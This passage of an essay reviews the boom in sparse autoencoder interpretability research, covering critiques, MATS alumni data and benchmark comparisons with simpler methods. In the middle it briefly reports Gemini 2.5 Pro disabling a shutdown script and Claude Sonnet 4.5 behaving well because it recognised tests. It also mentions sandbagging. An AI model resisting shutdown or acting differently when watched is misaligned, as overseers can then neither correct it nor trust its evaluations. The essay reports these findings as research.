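The streetlight critique doesn't fully explain the decline either. LessWrong posts on sparse autoencoders fell by more than half in 2025, although the tools were better than ever. If people had stayed only because the work was easy, the number of posts should not have fallen. A critic could answer that the tools stayed easy to use but new results became scarce, which is plausible given how crowded the subject already was in 2024. Both explanations may well be partly right, but we can't separate them using post counts.

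The last step matters most, because unless the critic shows that sparse autoencoders did not address an important problem, the earlier steps show only that the subject was convenient. The big laboratories' interest in the method suggests that it is important, but Wentworth has an argument that weakens this evidence. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. Offered two views of the risk, the executive adopts the one that is compatible with racing. Interpretability doesn't require a company to slow down, so a company may favour it for reasons other than its importance. The critic still needs a positive argument that the method is unimportant, and Wentworth turned out not to share the critic's view of interpretability as a whole.

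### The replies to Wentworth

In an exchange about this critique, Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on its 16-million-latent autoencoder, sympathised with the view that most "prosaic" alignment work, meaning work on AI built with today's methods, is streetlighting. But Gao added that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao compared the critics to the older language researchers who insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so made no progress on real intelligence. Gao argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look at first like work on its central difficulty.

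Wentworth accepted that 90% of anything is bad, but complained that in alignment the most *popular* work is bad. He proposed testing whether a piece of work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, with all the unpredictable changes that would involve. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI generally. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the first paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size. Gao suggested that interpretability might pass Wentworth's test, but said it could also be a dead end.

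Wentworth basically agreed about interpretability. He called 90% of it "crap (usually in streetlight-y ways)", but thought the pressures on what becomes popular there were not too bad, and said its culture was much closer to what he would want from an alignment field. He thought interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if humanity had about ten times as much time as he expected.

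Anyone who cites Wentworth's post against sparse autoencoders should mention this concession. But it doesn't exempt sparse autoencoders from the critique, because he was talking about interpretability as a whole, and yet another autoencoder variation by a newcomer could easily belong to his 90%. The condition about time is also a major one.

In a harsh review posted later under *The Field of AI Alignment*, the reviewer, apparently Thomas Kwa, argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems, though he grants that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem. This is an expected-value argument. Suppose progress on problem A would be worth 1,000 units and a newcomer has a one in 10,000 chance of making any, while progress on problem B would be worth 10 units and the chance is one in ten. The expected values are 0.1 and 1, so the newcomer should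 choose B. If progress on B is worth only half a unit, its expected value falls to 0.05 and A is the better choice. The man in the joke is wrong to search under the light because he knows his keys are in the park. Nobody knows with the same certainty that work on sparse autoencoders has no chance of success. The disagreement is about how much progress on them is worth, which a short training time or a falling error curve doesn't measure.

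Other commenters defended easy problems because they give feedback. One wrote that theoretical alignment work seems to lack any reliable sign that it is leading to something useful and not just to "a bunch of cool math". Another objected to the story of Alice, saying that people often claim a problem can't be tackled by trial and error when they have only stopped at the first apparent obstacle. On that view, Alice may have quit too early, and research on a hard problem may usually start with toy results like Bob's.

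Some commenters also supported Wentworth. One noted that Einstein took about ten years to develop an idea after first glimpsing it, and another pointed out that if good work shows nothing for years, funders can hardly tell whom to fund. A ten-week fellowship is a poor fit for work that slow. A third commenter saw the same fault in interpretability, and had argued earlier that too high a proportion of junior researchers choose that field.

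The review that appears to be Kwa's also says that Wentworth got the technical background of MATS scholars wrong. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48% of that cohort were studying for a bachelor's degree, master's degree or PhD, 17% had a master's as their highest qualification, and 10% already had a PhD. At least 27% therefore had a postgraduate degree, and Alice and Bob, straight out of a computer science course, are not typical of the group. But the 48% includes both undergraduates and doctoral students, and Wentworth's remarks about ordinary undergraduates were about the student clubs, not the people MATS selects. His more important claim is that few newcomers have the skills of a physics postdoc. That could well be true, since only 10% of the cohort had a PhD in any subject, though he is concerned with skills rather than degrees.

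It is unclear whether physicists would choose differently. The physicist Max Tegmark co-authored several papers on sparse autoencoders, so either physicists are also drawn to easy problems or at least one of them thought the subject was worth his time. Physicists who want to help may also end up in the same programmes as everyone else. A physics PhD student commented on the post that their only lead was to apply to MATS, and that this sounded like a great way to end up doing streetlight research.

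### Deference to admired researchers

A newcomer might also choose a subject because respected people recommend it, whether or not it is easy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticized mechanistic interpretability on similar grounds. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the attention the field gets should depend on its track record, not mainly on how Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers feel about it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suspect that the field appeals to mathematically minded researchers because they like the idea of a complete, mechanical explanation.

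Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability research has a bad record. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different data set. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, found neurons involved in one task, but those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott list sparse autoencoders last and call the returns from the whole field "roughly nonexistent".

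The history is a fair reason for caution, and somebody choosing a project in 2023 could have known most of it. But a list of disappointments leaves out the successes, so it can't give a failure rate. Hendrycks also has a stake in the comparison, because he works on representation engineering, which the essay recommends as the alternative. That approach looks for concepts in patterns of activity across many neurons. The LessWrong post *focus should no longer be put into SAEs...?* asks why the two approaches could not coexist.

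The evidence that researchers deferred to Anthropic is mixed. Most of the 2023 posts in LessWrong's index came before the company's famous paper. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability lower priority, and in April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more of it. Posts about sparse autoencoders fell that year, which should not have happened if researchers had simply followed Anthropic. They may have followed DeepMind instead. Neel Nanda, the most frequent co-author on the subject, worked there, so deference to admired researchers could have helped end the boom as well as sustain it.

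Some people left earlier, including Daniel Tan, who published *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* in December 2024. By the end of the month, a comment under the essay had linked to Wentworth's post. Unlike Bob, Tan left the subject by choice. Tan's example doesn't show how common this was, and Wentworth might not count it as an escape, since he thinks prosaic alignment work makes no progress on the hard problems.

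### Streetlight demos

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, criticized the evidence in Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet on the day it was released in May 2024. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) praised the "brilliant experiments" but said that the paper, like much prominent work before it, relied on illustrative examples, "streetlight demos" and cherry-picked proofs of concept. He also said it did not show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods at finding and fixing faults in a model.

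Suppose an autoencoder has a million latents and 1% of them steer the model cleanly. Its makers can then choose from 10,000 impressive demonstrations. An engineer who wants to remove ten particular behaviours may find a suitable latent for all ten or for none, and can hardly predict which from the demonstrations.

In a reply to a commenter, Casper said he wanted researchers to take a predetermined list of changes to a model's behaviour, such as one from a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, and try to make them with a sparse autoencoder. They would then compare the results with those of other methods, including further training, steering without an autoencoder, and changes to the training data. He admitted that a fair comparison would be awkward, because a sparse autoencoder needs a lot of computation before anyone can make the first edit, but he still thought baselines were needed.

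He had been asking for such tests for some time. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed a benchmark he had helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses", or behaviours hidden in a neural network. The researchers plant these behaviours themselves, so they know the right answer before they try the tool and can't choose the target to suit it.

Casper had also made ten predictions about Anthropic's paper on 5 May, before it came out. He scored it by adding 1 − *p* for each thing it did and subtracting *p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had given. Writing $o_i$ as 1 if prediction *i* came true and 0 if not, the total is:

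$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10}(o_i - p_i)$$

By his count, three of the predictions came true and the score was −0.74. His probabilities must therefore have added up to 3.74, which means he expected between three and four successes. The paper fell short of his expectations by less than one prediction, and he was also the judge, so the score is weak support for his criticism. Which predictions failed is more informative. One failed prediction was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour present in the training data, and do so competitively with other methods.

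A commenter found a separate reason not to trust selected examples. Latents are normally labelled from the texts that activate them most. The commenter looked at weaker activations of a latent that Anthropic had labelled as being about dangerous AI, and found texts that were clearly about the subject but barely activated it. A latent like that could look excellent in a demonstration and still miss many cases if used to detect dangerous behaviour. The commenter admitted to cherry-picking the example.

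Casper also thought Anthropic claimed too much when it promoted its results with statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He began to wonder whether the research was partly "safety washing", meaning work that mainly makes a company look responsible. He linked the publicity to a policy submission in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British parliament that recent advances had resolved AI's black box problem. Several commenters objected that the firm was to blame for its own false claim, and that Anthropic had been clear about how much work remained. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought broad claims helped to spread the misconception. The publicity also mattered for newcomers because, as another commenter noted, mechanistic interpretability was already among the most accessible and fashionable kinds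 of technical safety work.

He did not think sparse autoencoder research was misguided. He had listed six possible uses for it, and cited work by Marks and colleagues as a proof of concept on a practical task that nobody had cherry-picked. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later ran a test much like those he had asked for. They found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

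The best defence of Anthropic's paper was that it answered a different question, which was whether the method would work on a large model at all. One commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. That made comparisons with baselines a suitable job for newcomers.

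## The case for the boom as training and as exploratory science

According to the skill-building defence, a first project is worth doing for what it teaches, even if its findings matter little. A newcomer who compares a sparse autoencoder with a simpler method, for example, learns something about research whichever method performs better. Defenders of the boom also argue that sparse autoencoders were a reasonable scientific gamble, and that nobody could have worked out in advance what they would be good for. The two arguments are independent, and they support rather different projects.

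### What a sparse autoencoder project teaches

Beginners are usually bad at choosing research problems. In advice for newcomers that he updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. A beginner often finds out within hours that their code has a bug. "Research taste", the intuitions for coming up with good ideas and predicting which will work, takes far longer to learn, because a project may run for months before anyone can tell that its idea was poor. Nanda therefore tells beginners to learn the fast skills first. If they need taste before they have any, he tells them to "cheat" by making a small extension to an existing paper or getting an idea from a mentor.

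This describes many autoencoder projects of 2024 fairly well. If the point of a first project is practice, quick feedback and a ready-made idea are good reasons to choose an autoencoder project, and the ease that critics complain about is an advantage.

BatchTopK exercised most of the skills that defenders have in mind. Bussmann and Leask had to record activations, train autoencoders, set up a fair baseline and write up the results, including the unfavourable ones. They also tested the batch rule on an autoencoder trained without it, which is close to an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see whether it matters.

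Much of this transfers to other safety work. Training a linear probe or building a steering direction also starts with recording activations at a chosen layer. Fair baselines, ablations and experience getting a training run to finish are useful in nearly all machine learning research. Knowing how to revive dead latents or pick a sparsity penalty is much less useful to someone who leaves the subject. Nanda lists using a sparse autoencoder among the core techniques for beginners, but says they don't need to write code that trains one.

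A project like this also gives newcomers little practice in deciding what to measure, one of the hardest parts of research, because reconstruction error and L0 come ready-made. Choosing a measure is much of the difficulty in studying whether a model deceives its developers.

Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team claimed in late 2025 that the skills, tools and tastes of mechanistic interpretability researchers transfer well to neglected problems outside the field. One of their examples is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes seemed to resist being shut down. While working through maths problems in a terminal, the model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused, because it could not both finish the maths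 and comply with the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

Good interpretability researchers form a hypothesis and then intervene to test it, so this is some evidence that their habits transfer. But the investigation didn't involve activations, and a capable researcher from another field could have read the same reasoning and made the same guess.

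Anthropic provides a better example for the defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering direction for that recognition from the model's activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. Somebody who had learned to steer a small model with an autoencoder's latents would already know the basic operation. Lindsey's team, however, were experienced researchers at a leading laboratory, so the example shows that the skills are valuable, but it doesn't show how well a ten-week project teaches them.

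### Where the researchers went

Some early sparse autoencoder researchers now have jobs that use the skills but not necessarily the method. Hoagy Cunningham, first author on the 2023 paper that came out of MATS, works at Anthropic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda praised Cunningham's recent research showing that probes work well on the most advanced models, even for detecting requests for serious help with bioweapons or cybercrime.

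Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24, wrote SAELens. MATS reports that he is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. His team there has published on detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Bloom also maintained TransformerLens, a popular code library for interpretability, so autoencoders were only part of his training.

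These are real successes, but anyone tracing alumni will find the successful ones first. MATS has also surveyed its alumni, which should give a sample less skewed toward success, and it keeps a record of their publications.

| Data | People covered | Share who published |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in early to mid 2024 of the first four cohorts | 72, a 46% response | 68% |
| Surveys and interviews on the spring 2024 extension | 16 and 18 of 36 scholars | about 75% |
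| Publication record for the same extension | 25 | 76% |
| Survey in the third quarter of 2025, by people's latest cohort | 106 of 123 respondents | 64% |

None of these figures separates people who worked on sparse autoencoders from everyone else. The figure for the spring 2024 extension is probably the most relevant, because about half of the final presentations in the preceding winter cohort featured some kind of interpretability research.

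The extension ran from April to July. MATS counts a paper, a forum post or a codebase as publishing, so 75% is a fairly generous figure. It is unclear how many scholars had a paper accepted after peer review. According to the report's summary, 57% of those who published did, or about 43% of the cohort, but according to the body of the report, 57% of the whole cohort did.

Five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 scholars who answered the career questions were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Six were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants. Most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined a laboratory in a technical job that was not about safety.

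Employers' demand for experience is a problem for the claim that a first research project prepares people for the best-known jobs. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed employers in the field and found that the large laboratories most wanted experienced "Iterators" with a strong machine learning background. Their safety teams needed people to run a long backlog of experiments. Someone who has spent months training and comparing autoencoders seems suited to that work, but may not have enough experience to be hired. Scholars in the extension worried about job advertisements that asked for three to five years of engineering, which no fellowship can supply.

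MATS's survey of its first four cohorts had better results. Of the respondents, 49% were employed or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The most common publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. But more than half of the alumni didn't answer. Among respondents, 68% had published something. The share for all alumni would be 31% if none of the others had published and 85% if all of them had. It is probably nearer the top of that range, given later cohorts' publication record, though people with nothing to report seem less likely to fill in a survey.

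MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses that record, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey. It found papers by 19 of the 25 people whose last cohort was the spring 2024 extension. That share is close to what the survey suggested, although the two counts define publishing differently and some scholars had more time to publish.

In the 2025 survey, when MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was "Increased research/technical skill", with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The last three total 75, so the benefits seem to lie at least as much in credentials and contacts as in skills. A paper on sparse autoencoders can help with all of these, but credentials and contacts don't make someone a better researcher. Much of their benefit comes from winning a job over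 another candidate, which helps the winner more than the field.

According to the analysis, respondents chose to take part and are probably more engaged and successful than other alumni. *MATS fellow selection*, an overview of the same project by MATS (2026), recommends treating the survey as an upper bound. The programme's headline figure is that 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, but in an advertisement for its summer 2026 cohort, MATS applied it only to people who graduated before 2025, who have had longer to find a job.

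### Whether they would have done as well anyway

Even a perfect survey would show only what happened to MATS alumni. We can't credit the programme unless we know what they would have done without it, or sparse autoencoders unless we know what they would have learned from a different project.

MATS accepted about 15% of its applicants in winter 2023–24. According to Ryan Kidd, its chief executive, many of those it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, and some already have experience in AI safety research. People this good might well have entered the field without MATS. Kidd says the programme focuses more on speeding up their progress than on persuading them to work on AI safety. He thinks that without it they would realistically get a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails.

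In the survey of the first four MATS cohorts, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports a separate survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, in which more than 60% named a particular field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. These respondents are unlikely to all be wrong, but people are poor at judging what they would have done otherwise, and someone could answer "possibly" with little confidence that MATS made the difference.

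The publication record shows some signs of selection. Among people whose last cohort was the main winter 2023–24 programme, 14 of 26 went on to publish, compared with 19 of the 25 who continued into the extension. For summer 2024, the figures are 26 of 42 and 31 of 33. The extension gives people more time to finish a paper, but admission to it is also selective, so either training or selection would produce this gap. For the two cohorts where MATS scored applicants' earlier publications, that score contributed more than any other feature to predicting whether they published afterwards, so at least some of the later success reflects differences that existed before the programme.

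Other data are more favourable to the training explanation. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of MATS's analysis, tried to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from their applications. In three recent cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. If the programme merely collected people who were already excellent, one might expect the applications to predict more. But everyone in the data had already passed a demanding selection, which leaves less variation to explain, and mentors' ratings are noisy. Mentors also tend to give a fellow similar scores on every dimension. A single general factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation, so the ratings are of little use for identifying which skills a fellow picked up.

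A randomised trial would be far better evidence, and Kidd has discussed one as a hypothetical. MATS would list the applicants it was happy to accept, admit some of them by lottery and follow everyone on the list for 6 to 18 months. If 80% of those admitted went on to work in AI safety but 60% of those turned away did too, the programme's effect would be 20 percentage points, and most of the alumni working in the field would have done so without it.

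Even a lottery for places wouldn't show whether autoencoders were the right thing to practise on. Alumni who worked on other subjects are a useful comparison. In the summer of 2023, Nina Panickssery worked at MATS on steering a language model without an autoencoder. Her paper won an award at a leading language research conference, and she joined Anthropic. Johannes Treutlein, who started with a largely conceptual project on the risks of AI systems that only make predictions, also works there. Cody Rushing went from MATS to Redwood Research to work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm. A handful of careers can't show which subject teaches more, but they make it hard to argue that a newcomer needed sparse autoencoders to get a good start.

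Some alumni doubted that a research fellowship was the best training. One thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, where the technical problems were harder. Without the fellowship, another would probably have spent more time learning to code.

Sparse autoencoders had one advantage as teaching material. Scholars in the extension who worked on interpretability praised the field's tools and tutorials, and Nanda's training phase. But this advantage came more from the effort people had put into the tools than from the method itself, so other subjects could catch up. By 2024, people testing models for dangerous abilities had Inspect, a UK AI Security Institute framework with decent tutorials. When MATS asked scholars what they still wanted help with, one answer was reinforcement learning for language models, which a standard autoencoder project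 doesn't teach.

The skill-building defence also applies only for a limited time. Nanda recommends that beginners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about novelty. After that, he says, they should gradually become more ambitious and pay more attention to whether the project matters. By September 2025, he was warning people at this later stage against small refinements to sparse autoencoders, work he called the tail end of a fad. On this advice, a month of practice on a well-worn subject is sensible, but a ten-week fellowship followed by a six-month extension needs further justification.

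### Sparse autoencoders as a scientific gamble

One possible justification for the boom is that the research itself was worth trying. Nanda's team took up sparse autoencoders because, in 2023, they looked like a possible way to turn any activation into parts that people could read, which would have made a lot of other interpretability work far easier. He told 80,000 Hours that ambitious interpretability always had a good chance of failing, but also enough chance of getting really far to be worth the attempt. He still thinks it was right to try, although he no longer sees a realistic way to understand a model fully enough to guarantee its safety.

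The disappointing results that came later, some of them from newcomers, don't refute this, because a reasonable gamble can still lose. Dan Hendrycks has replied that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable", and he deserves some credit for leaving interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. But a correct prediction of failure alone doesn't show that the bet was bad, because its supporters also thought failure was likely. They disagreed with him about how likely success was and how much it would be worth.

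In late 2025, the DeepMind team argued that interpretability researchers should start from a theory of change, an account of how their work will lead to a good outcome. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects because he expects such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He thinks it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. They would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

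This is the best argument for the early work on sparse autoencoders. If Cunningham and his co-authors had needed to show how their latents would prevent a catastrophe, they might never have started. Ngo also thinks the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent with goals. He has doubts about the rest because he can't tell whether it helps, does harm or makes no difference.

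One weakness of the Newton and Darwin examples is that we remember them because they succeeded, while plenty of curious people spent their lives on alchemy. One commenter also worried that curiosity had helped cause the danger that safety researchers are trying to reduce, because it had been the main driver of AI progress until recently.

Ngo's reply to that commenter makes his argument a weaker defence of the boom as a whole. He said that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the turn to deep learning put that work on hold in favour of optimising more "legible metrics". But many autoencoder papers in 2024 tried to lower reconstruction error at the same L0, and few metrics are more legible than that. By Ngo's standard, the people trying to find out whether language models have interpretable parts were doing exploratory science, while many of those who proposed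 the next activation rule were doing something closer to engineering. Newcomers seem to have done a good deal of the second kind of work.

The DeepMind authors anticipated part of Ngo's objection. They grant that they might be giving up breakthroughs for quick wins, say that their own team disagrees about the right balance, and agree that some of the field should do purely curiosity-driven work. But they expect curiosity-driven work to attract more people than its value warrants, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind, so they think the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose something more practical. This argument about oversupply could be correct even if Ngo is right about where breakthroughs come from, though the authors admit that their evidence for it is mostly their impression of the field.

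They also recommend that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, then try to show that their findings make some difference on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a safety goal. The team's own ambitious target for this period is two weeks. Researchers can choose the task afterwards, to suit the finding, and if they can't find one, they may extend the period once. The team say they mainly want people to consciously decide to continue instead of drifting.

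How much a limit like this costs depends on how soon a good idea starts to look good. Suppose one idea in 20 is good, and a researcher has a year. With a two-week limit they can try 26 ideas, but if they give each idea six months they can try only two. If every good idea shows promise within two weeks, the chance of finding at least one is:

$$1 - 0.95^{26} \approx 74\%$$

Spending six months on each idea gives only about a 10% chance of success over a year, even if six months is always enough to recognise a good idea. If only one good idea in ten shows promise within two weeks, the chance of success on each two-week attempt falls from 5% to 0.5%, and 26 attempts give about 12%, which is barely better. If good ideas take even longer to show promise, the time limit does harm. Ngo and the DeepMind team can agree about the arithmetic and still disagree about what to do, because nobody knows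 how long good ideas in interpretability take to show promise.

Sparse autoencoders are an awkward test case. They produced promising, readable latents within months, so a two-week check would probably not have stopped the work. The DeepMind team complains that it then spent the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* without learning much about whether the method could really provide an interpretable account of any activation. On this view, trying the method was reasonable, but finding out whether it worked took too long. The team now thinks it would have learned faster from proxy tasks than from measuring reconstruction and sparsity.

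*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, argues that judging interpretability against baselines may do more harm than the problem it is meant to fix. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, and they then have to compete with methods that skip that work. The research that survives is whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. This is a reasonable fear, particularly for a young method. The DeepMind researchers answer that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers can try to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, or make a prediction from their explanation and check it. That deals with much of the objection, but a win over a baseline is easier to publish than a correct prediction about a model's internals, so the pressure the critique describes could well persist.

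Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague of Nanda's, disagreed with Ngo more fundamentally. He thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from what Ngo calls engineering, which includes a lot of ordinary academic science. He also thinks such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI, whereas Ngo thinks relying on it means relying on luck. Someone who sides with Shah can still defend sparse autoencoders, but only by pointing to what the method is good for.

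Curiosity-driven research has worked well for some teams. Lindsey's group at Anthropic picks an interesting question and tries one technique after another until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind authors consider the group unusually successful, but don't expect its reasons for working this way to apply to many of their readers.

Open-ended exploration suits newcomers least, because it depends on research taste, the skill that takes longest to learn. A well-studied subject with quick feedback is good for practice but a poor place to look for unexpected results. In 2023, Cunningham's team could claim to be both practising and exploring, since the subject was new and the experiments were cheap to run. By the summer of 2024, a newcomer usually had to choose between the two. The DeepMind team suggests that early-career researchers compromise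 by picking a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then deciding whether to change it. Even checking only every two weeks, a fellow on a ten-week programme would have four chances to change course before the end.

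## How sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's latents against one. They can instead test whether the autoencoder does better than a simpler method on a particular task. Several teams did this between October 2024 and March 2025, and the autoencoders mostly did worse. Later work has narrowed some of the gaps, mainly in steering, and has found a few tasks where autoencoders do better.

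### AxBench: steering and detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two layers each of Google's instruction-following models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

Most of the simpler methods needed training examples, and the team used 144 per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the half that didn't. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

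The simplest method, DiffMean, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for detection and steering together. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept, or asking another model whether a text contains it.

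The team measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

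$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge gets no credit if it ignores the question. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
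| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows use the same autoencoders, but detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the team used the training examples to pick the latent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from bad labels, not from a lack of suitable latents. Wu and colleagues themselves said that poor automatic labels were partly to blame. But a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, which suggests that the detection test was fairly easy and that 0.917 is not an impressive score.

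Better selection didn't help with steering, where prompting was far ahead. DiffMean beat the autoencoder in 58.7% of head-to-head comparisons, a fairly modest lead. The autoencoder steered better than the linear probe, whose direction was excellent for detecting a concept but nearly useless for making the model produce it.

### Choosing better latents for steering

Four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation for the poor steering scores. The usual labels describe what activates a latent, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Turning it up had no effect until the strength was very high, and then the model wrote "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 hardly reflected its input, but turning it up made the model write a sensible sentence about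 a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues identified useful latents by giving the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplifying one latent, and measuring how much more likely its associated words became. This takes one model run per latent and no labelled examples. On Gemma 2 9B, steering only with latents that scored at least 0.1 on this test gave AxBench scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 at both.

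Even without the filter, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387, well above the 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark, so something else in their set-up accounts for part of the gain. The filter works by discarding latents, and in a sample from all layers, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The filtered averages seem to cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while LoRA's average covers all 500. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded concepts.

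Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) tried replacing the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they counted how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched those counts. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as before, so the difference probably came from the labels and the selection of pairs.

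This is good evidence that AxBench understated what a well-chosen latent can do. However, the method starts with the latents that best match a tag rather than with a concept that someone needs. It also requires labelled data, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders is that they don't need it. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a kind of "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for research than in products.

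Researchers also haven't agreed on how to choose the latents. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing those that correlate best with a behaviour, as is common, consistently misses better ones.

### Probing when the data are poor

Linear probes do very well when labelled data are plentiful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for conditions in which probes would be expected to do poorly. If an autoencoder has already split an activation into meaningful parts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data.

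The team collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope autoencoders and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they passed the activation at the last token through the autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a classifier to those latents. They compared this classifier with ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard classifiers.

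With so many methods and data sets, an autoencoder will win somewhere by luck. The team guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without autoencoders among the options. Adding an option can make the results worse. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on new data, while an autoencoder classifier scores 0.91 and 0.88. The practitioner switches to the autoencoder and scores 0.01 lower on new data.

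With ample data, the practitioner chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. Adding autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The team also randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were corrupted too, they compared one autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

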